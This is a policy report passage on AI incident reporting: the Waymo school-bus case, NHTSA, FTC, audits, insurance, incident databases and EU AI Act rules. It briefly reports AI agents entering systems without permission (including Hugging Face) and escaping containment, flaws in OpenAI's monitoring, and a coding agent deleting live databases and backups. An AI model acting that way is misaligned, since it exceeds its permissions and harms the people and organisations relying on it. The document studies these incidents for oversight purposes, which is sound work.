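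There are also too few people who can do the work. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed experts in conventional security and AI, and AISI's tests of biological safeguards needed experts in biology. Brundage and colleagues note that most governments struggle to hire and keep such specialists. Companies update their products often, so even a good test soon goes out of date unless someone can repeat it. The few available experts should reserve deep investigations for the most serious incidents, while researchers with ordinary accounts can look for simpler faults like the heater agent's.

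Confidentiality terms make the shortage worse, because some capable researchers refuse to sign them. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent. Under similar terms, Aim would have needed Microsoft's consent to tell anyone about EchoLeak, even after the fix. OpenAI's terms cover all findings and communications. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers notify governments and other affected developers at once, and publish a general account after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. This is a better rule for dangerous flaws than permanent silence or immediate publication.

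## What can regulators do that no one else can?

A regulator can make a company hand over internal records that outside researchers see only if the company agrees. In the heater case, a product-safety authority with the right legal powers could demand logs from the retailer, the software firm and the developer. It could also get the software firm's client list and ask every shop on it the same questions. If the answers showed that the agent ignored recall notices in a dozen shops, the authority could order the firm to fix the agent or withdraw it.

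Automated driving is the best example of these powers because its reporting rules are the most developed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve automated driving systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, and NHTSA investigates when something seems wrong, so it needs to hear about failures quickly.

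### The Standing General Order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to every manufacturer and operator on the order's attached list, including carmakers such as Ford and suppliers such as Nvidia.

The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

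| Event | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Both | 5 days |
| Crash after which a vehicle needs towing | Automated driving only | 5 days |
| Other crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
| Crash with less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
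| Dangerous driving without a collision | Neither | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts, so it can't wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for incomplete crash reports.

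Companies must report the vehicle's identification number, its movement before the crash, the damage and injuries, what data exist, and a written account of events. The only answers they may ask NHTSA to keep confidential are the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account. These are the answers most likely to explain a crash, so if NHTSA withholds them, the public can count crashes but can't learn why they happened.

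NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes how the 2025 revision of the order reduced the paperwork. The revision introduced the five-day deadline for the most serious crashes and the $1,000 threshold for lesser ones. Companies no longer have to file a report in months without a crash, update a report when they have learned nothing new, or duplicate another company's report. NHTSA also removed questions it did not consider critical to safety. It estimates that the remaining reports take companies 19,208 hours a year. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

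NHTSA declined to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because they would increase the burden on companies. It has good evidence for asking less about minor crashes, having reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and found that reports of small bumps are rarely useful. It has no such experience with near misses, because the order has always defined a crash as a physical impact. It relies on sources such as public complaints and news reports to find out about near misses.

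The common form makes companies easier to compare, but only roughly. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed to support figures adjusted for factors such as distance driven. A company with twice as many crashes may have driven ten times as far. NHTSA also says some companies confused the two kinds of system in earlier reports, and it has been working with them to correct the data.

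### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The car belonged to Waymo, an Alphabet-owned robotaxi company that both develops the driving system and operates the cars.

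NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. When it opened an investigation on 17 October, it had no complaints or manufacturer reports about the problem on file (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had not hit anything, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

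The proof came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief says bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The Atlanta case prompted the district to review its footage. It found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, and the notices went to Waymo as the registered owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

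Only Waymo could explain why its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that release, the system sometimes treated a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

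Austin ISD did not think Waymo's fix was working. Its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counts five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

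The five violations didn't prove that the fix had failed. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software, and the district had no way of knowing which version each car was running.

### The agency's questions and the recall

NHTSA could question Waymo about its response. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, sent Waymo an email, which NHTSA later published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving, or planned to stop, at the times when the district had asked it to, whether there was a suitable software fix, and, if so, whether Waymo would file a recall for it. Eight days later Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo doesn't mention the email in its account of the decision, so it is uncertain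 how much the email influenced it.

A much longer demand followed on 3 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains 12 numbered requests, backed by the same daily penalties as the Standing General Order. For every incident, Waymo had to supply the following:

- the exact software version, time and location
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
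- any contact between the car and a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere
- how Waymo had found out about the incident and what it thought had caused it

NHTSA also asked for every relevant software change since March 2020 and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number matters because Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. The district can count violations with its cameras, but nobody can calculate a violation rate without the number of encounters.

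Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the recall changed none of them. But it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy whose results the agency could check later.

Waymo's explanation also doesn't account for all the violations, if the dates recorded by Atlanta's schools are right. The company reported that the fault first appeared with the August release, and it linked 12 citations to the fault, the first from 25 September. But the schools had recorded cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

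### Violations after the fix

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

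This differs from the fault that Waymo had described in its recall. In the autumn, the software wrongly decided that the car was blocking the bus. In January, the car stopped and asked for help, and Waymo's assistant gave it the wrong answer. Fixing the software fault would not prevent that mistake. The bus cameras could record the car stopping and setting off again, but not its exchange with the assistant.

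The account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not enforce them. It opened its investigation on 23 January, with Waymo and the school district as parties, and published these preliminary findings on 3 March. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

By then the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, or 23 according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The NTSB's findings don't include a total. Depending on the count, four or five violations had come to light since the November letter. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four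 since the update.

On the day the NTSB opened its investigation, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). The Standing General Order required Waymo to report the collision because it involved a pedestrian, so NHTSA did not have to rely on a journalist or a school district to learn of it.

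NHTSA took up the school bus incidents again in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's count includes the first 19 incidents in Austin, at least 20 must have happened after the fix, far more than the school district had made public by January.

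The exact number is not public because NHTSA withheld its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. A recall query is also not a finding that the fix failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The absence of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because citations depend on someone recording the violation.

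| Party | Evidence it held | What the evidence established |
|---|---|---|
| News media | Report of the Atlanta incident | A driverless car had passed a stopped bus |
| Austin school district | Video from its buses | Violations were frequent, and continued after the fix |
| Waymo | Software history, monitoring data, messages with remote assistants | What caused the first known fault |
| NTSB | Video and details of the remote exchange | A wrong human answer preceded one later violation |
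| NHTSA | Incidents gathered in its investigation | Most known violations came after the fix |

The school district was the first to show that the fix was not enough, using cameras it had installed to catch human drivers. The NTSB then described how one of the later violations happened, and NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo could have put this together sooner than anyone else because it had the software history, the remote-assistance messages and the citations.

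### Staff, live data and small events

NHTSA sent its formal request 47 days after it opened the investigation and gave Waymo another 48 days to answer. In those first 47 days, Waymo found the fault, wrote the fix and installed it on every car. A regulator without live data from the vehicles will nearly always be slower than the company. This is tolerable when the company acts responsibly, but it means the company makes most of the early decisions about containment.

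Waymo has made those decisions differently in other cases. In a 2026 recall over cars driving into flooded roads, it restricted where and when they could operate while it worked on a permanent remedy. Its report did not describe that remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to supply the description when it acknowledged the report (NHTSA, 2026). In a case involving construction zones, Waymo (2026) reported that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started to install new software. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during school hours but had no power to impose one. NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours but did not tell it to stop.

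Regulators also depend on companies for technical analysis. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the system's decisions in each incident and to produce video showing the car's planned path alongside its predictions for other road users. Waymo's engineers choose how to answer these requests, and NHTSA needs specialists who can tell whether the answers are complete. Such specialists are as scarce here as they are in AI testing. A regulator can partly make up for the shortage by demanding the raw records as well as the explanation, so that an outside expert can check the explanation against them.

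The gap below the reporting threshold would be easier to close. Waymo already receives its citations and files monthly reports on minor crashes. Adding one line to those reports with the number of citations for each type of offence would have shown NHTSA the pattern without hundreds of separate reports. The count would miss violations that nobody recorded, but it would have been better than waiting for a news report.

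### The Federal Trade Commission and general-purpose AI

No US agency can both require ongoing incident reports and order recalls for chatbots or general-purpose agents, as NHTSA can for vehicles. Laws written for AI now require some developers to report certain incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate developers under its much older consumer-protection powers.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which the companies' agents entered corporate and government systems without permission, including the intrusion into Hugging Face. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

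The details come from the news site Axios, as relayed by other outlets. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC planned to seek testimony from senior executives and send demands to other AI companies. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

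The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A deceptive practice is one likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An unfair practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The request for marketing materials makes sense under the first test. If a company advertised that its agents were safely contained while its incident records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the two, whereas most outsiders see only the advertisement.

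The second test can apply to poor safeguards even if the company never made a false claim. The FTC has acted against companies that did not take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the current investigation focuses on whether the developers took reasonable precautions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that results in a hack.

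It is less clear whether consumer law reaches that far. Hugging Face was not a customer whom OpenAI had misled, and to call the break-in unfair, the FTC would probably have to show that it injured consumers or was likely to. An agent's escape from a test that harmed nobody would be even harder to classify as deceptive or unfair, though other developers might learn a great deal from it. In the heater case, a dangerous interaction between the developer's new model and somebody else's search tool may not break consumer law if the developer took reasonable care and promised nothing false.

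The FTC also has no equivalent of a vehicle recall, so to change a product it generally has to win a case or negotiate a settlement. During an investigation, it usually keeps the documents it obtains confidential, which protects trade secrets but leaves other companies unable to check their own systems for the same fault. Its subpoenas do not require the whole industry to report future incidents.

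Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the FTC to order many companies to answer the same questions for a study, without accusing any of them. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships in generative AI, and gave them 45 days to answer. With a similar order on incidents, it could ask every major developer how often its agents had exceeded their permissions, how it had found out, and how many tasks the agents had carried out in total. The FTC could then compare rates instead of raw counts, using a total that the Standing General Order does not collect in any form.

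## What do auditors, insurers and incident databases contribute?

A fault can be too rare for any one organisation to recognise yet harm people every week across all the organisations that use the same system. A regulator can look for such faults by demanding records. Auditors, insurers, incident databases and industry groups also gather information from many organisations, but they mostly depend on someone hiring them, making a claim or volunteering a report.

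### How pooling reveals a rare fault

Suppose the software firm in the heater case sells its agent to 200 shops, and each shop's customers use it 1,000 times a month. If the agent gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses on average, each shop can expect 0.1 cases a month. In a given month, a shop has about a 90.5% chance of no cases (0.9999^1000), a 9.5% chance of at least one, and a 0.5% chance of two or more.

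In a typical month, about 181 shops see nothing wrong, 18 see one odd answer and one sees two. A manager who sees a single odd answer will probably treat it as a fluke, and will wait ten months on average for another. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Across all the shops there are about 20 cases a month, enough for someone reading them together to notice that they all involve recalled products.

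This calculation assumes that one case doesn't make another more or less likely. AI faults often break that assumption, because a model gives the same bad answer whenever the same situation comes up. In the original story, one shop had forty cases in a day. If the 20 cases a month came in bursts of forty, the pool would receive a burst every two months on average and have about a 61% chance of receiving no cases in a given month. The shop with the burst might then work out the problem alone, so pooling helps most when cases are rare and scattered.

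Twenty reports is also the most the pool could expect to receive. If the shops notice and report one case in ten, the pool gets two. The reports also need to include the model's name and version so that someone can match them.

| Body | What it receives | What it can't see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or certifier | Internal documents, test results and interviews, one client at a time | Events after the check; anything the client did not record | Usually the company it audits |
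| Insurer | Applications, safety tests, and claims with evidence of loss | Near misses; uninsured or excluded losses | Policyholders, through premiums |
| Public incident database | News stories and public submissions | Failures that nobody publicises; internal logs | Governments fund the OECD; a non-profit and a university group run two others |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities that members share | Most accidents at deployers; problems at non-members | Its member companies |

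### Auditors and certifiers

An auditor can check whether a company is ready for an incident and whether it kept the promises it made after the last one. At the software firm, an auditor could call the weekend contact number, ask staff to retrieve the logs from a past Monday, and ask the repaired agent the heater question. Without such checks, customers have only the company's word. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

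The fullest proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models comes from Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A serious incident would trigger a new review, and an audit's conclusions would lapse once the facts behind them changed. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
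- Level 2 adds more non-public information and a broader look at the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

At level 1, an auditor who is told that there were no incidents may have little means of checking. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the hacking failures of July 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. A victim such as Hugging Face can also disclose an incident, but an incident inside a developer's own systems may have no outside witness. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their internal models, unedited reasoning traces and private information about how they monitored their own use of AI, but they took part voluntarily.

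The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer that skips one can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

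These audits will cover only part of incident response. The act limits them to the section on the developer's safety framework, although Levi and colleagues describe them as covering the developer's obligations under the act. That section includes procedures for identifying and responding to critical incidents, but the duty to report them is in a separate section. The framework also concerns catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an auditor would have no need to ask about the heater. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy material or take notes away, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for an auditor with several clients to connect their failures.

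Two California laws signed in September 2026 require auditors who check compliance with the state's AI rules to register, and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that audits are voluntary, though having one can reduce a company's legal liability. The same month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI has also endorsed a federal bill that would require outside reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The pledge and the endorsement both concern future work. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the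 leading developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

Like other evaluators, auditors may go easy on a company to keep its business. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators admit to being careful for this reason. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a good rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A common fund would address the problem better than the Illinois rule on fees, as long as someone other than the developer also chose the auditor.

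Supporters of auditing also have financial interests. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, has received money from employees of leading AI companies and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two AIUC employees co-wrote the audit proposal.

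### Insurers

Insurers pay for failures, so they have a reason to find out what caused them. A policyholder who wants compensation has to document the loss. The law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim's cyber policy may also cover the cost of the incident response. That could give the insurer a view of the investigation. An insurer with thousands of business customers might therefore learn of AI failures that never reach the press.

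Many insurers cannot identify AI-related claims in their own files. AIUC, working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning it falls under conventional policies not written with AI in mind. A claim over a chatbot's bad advice, for example, might look like any other professional negligence claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

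In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Because this is a share of professionals, it doesn't show how many losses there were and can't replace claims data.

Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. US insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. If the retailer's policy contained such a clause, its insurer would probably reject a claim for the lodger's burn and would have little reason to investigate the agent.

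Leading cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, but their policies are usually designed for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software broke safety rules by using a valid access key with too many permissions, and deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that a cyber policy might not cover such a case, because nobody broke in.

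Insurance depends much more than detection does on accidents being independent. An insurer can predict the yearly total of unrelated accidents at 200 shops fairly well and charge for it, but if one model update causes accidents at all 200, the claims arrive together. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. Some insurers exclude such events from coverage, so they don't receive the claims that would be most useful for tracing a shared fault.

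AIUC tries to use the price of insurance to make agents safer. It combines a safety standard, audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and cover priced on the results (Fortune, 2025). The voice-software company ElevenLabs says it was the first to get a policy backed by AIUC's certification. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, with scenarios modelled on documented AI failures (Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*). The policy is evidence that insurers will accept such tests as grounds for cover. Finding out whether certified agents cause fewer losses would require comparing their insurance claims with those of similar uncertified agents, adjusted for usage.

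This approach will probably influence small vendors more than the largest developers. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Developers of that size can do without a $50 million policy, but a start-up whose customers insist on insurance has to pass the tests to get it.

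### Public incident databases

Anyone can search the public AI incident databases. Besides the AI Incident Database, they include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports automatically, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies incidents by cause and type of harm. AIAAIC records AI controversies as well as incidents.

No single database is close to complete. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three of them and removed duplicates, 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents appeared only in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied the other 2,872. Even the combined collection misses incidents that the press and public did not report. If the 200 shops had 20 bad answers in a month and nobody was hurt, the databases would probably record none of them.

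Incident databases also have trouble counting repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe an open problem of whether recurrences, or harms from one model across many deployments, should count as one incident or several. Allmendinger and colleagues followed the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode once. Under that rule, the forty heater conversations would probably be a single incident. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of different failures, but it hides how often each one happens.

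The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool can look up earlier failures of similar tools, and a tester can turn those failures into test cases. Researchers can also use the databases to check what companies disclose.

### Comparing incidents with company filings

Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study by Allmendinger and colleagues, examined whether these disclosures cover the kinds of harm the companies' AI systems cause.

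Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether each incident's type of risk appeared in the filings in force when the incident began, and then whether that risk appeared in the next filing or the company reported the incident separately.

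| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the method. In November 2024 the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet mentioned that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing.

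Alphabet's two cases fit a wider pattern. Companies disclosed the relevant risk in the filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when it could cost them money, for example through a lawsuit. The gap also appeared within individual companies, so it doesn't come only from a few large ones with unusual habits.

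Companies had already disclosed the risk in their filings for 58% of incidents involving systems they provided, but for only 24% of incidents involving systems they had just deployed. Deployers may know less about a system's weaknesses, or may rely on general warnings about defective products. A hospital or retailer that wants to learn from other deployers will find little in their filings.

Companies now disclose AI risks more often. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a risk that never appeared in the filings, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But a disclosure can be a vague sentence about AI in general. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk disclosure with details specific to the incident.

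The study leaves out companies that filed nothing with the US securities regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The incidents come mostly from press coverage, and language models did most of the coding, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The undisclosed share also depends on how strictly one matches the risks. It falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure. Failing to disclose a risk is not necessarily illegal, since one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a very large company.

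### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum pools information that never reaches the public. A March 2025 agreement among its six member companies lets them share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that a group is trying to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing incident response plans.

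This could help a developer fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, and the restrictions make it easier for competitors to speak openly. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

The pool is also unlikely to help with ordinary accidents. A model's tendency to rely on the first document it reads might count as a flaw, but the agreement focuses on the most serious risks. The 200 shops' cases would reach the Forum only if the shops told the software firm, the firm told the model's developer, and the developer considered the problem serious enough to share. The Forum hopes to include more developers and to explore sharing with governments.

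### Counts without a measure of use

The number of failures in any of these pools can't show by itself whether AI is becoming safer. Suppose the 200 shops record 20 cases in January and 40 in July. If customers used the agent 200,000 times in both months, the failure rate doubled. If use rose to 400,000, the rate stayed the same, and if it rose to 800,000, the rate halved. The count could also have doubled because staff became better at reporting.

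Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing number the denominator, meaning the total number of opportunities for harm. Santoro considers driving the one area where this problem is largely solved, because companies can count miles. Even there, the federal crash reports don't include the miles driven. Nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, and for deepfakes there is no agreed unit to count.

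Health care has several possible denominators. Imagine a hospital where AI-related errors harm 10 patients in a month:

| What the hospital counts | Number in the month | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the AI system | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to its advice | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Patient stays during which it was active | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

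The choice of unit affects the rate's trend as well as its size. If the hospital set the system to produce scores three times as often, the harm rate per output could fall by two-thirds without any patient being safer. Decisions are probably the best unit for judging how AI affects care, but Santoro notes that most health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Even with a reliable rate, the hospital would need to compare similar patients treated without AI to show that AI caused the harm.

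Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact that tries to estimate both the rate of harm and the scale of use for different types of incident. Companies could make these estimates much better by sharing usage data. Developers that charge by use already measure it, and a shop can count its AI agent's conversations. Companies may not want competitors to see these numbers, but they could give them in confidence to an auditor or database that publishes only the rates. Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate claims per policy, though one policy might cover a hundred conversations a month and another a million.

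## Who must report what to whom under current law?

Reporting laws require some disclosures that would otherwise be voluntary, but each law covers only certain companies, systems and harms. For example, no AI law would require the retailer in the heater case to report the lodger's burn. The EU's rules for deployers apply to "high-risk" uses, which don't include ordinary customer service, and the American state laws apply to catastrophes. The retailer might have to notify a product-safety authority, but only because it sold a dangerous heater.

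The EU's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules, with one set for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models are in force as of December 2026, but the EU has postponed most of those for high-risk systems.

### The chain for high-risk systems

The act's reporting duties begin with a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

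- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold for most kinds of harm. The item on fundamental rights has no threshold, so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant might qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The act does not define a plain "incident", and the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), confirms that the act does not require anyone to report one.

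Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as its system is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system in its own business and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

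Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest date for the provider's report |
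|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, such as one operator repeating the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It then has to investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

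For providers that already have to report similar events under other EU laws, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* explains. The act treats medical devices the same way, so if a sepsis model contributed to a death, the report would follow the EU's medical-device rules.

### What applies in December 2026

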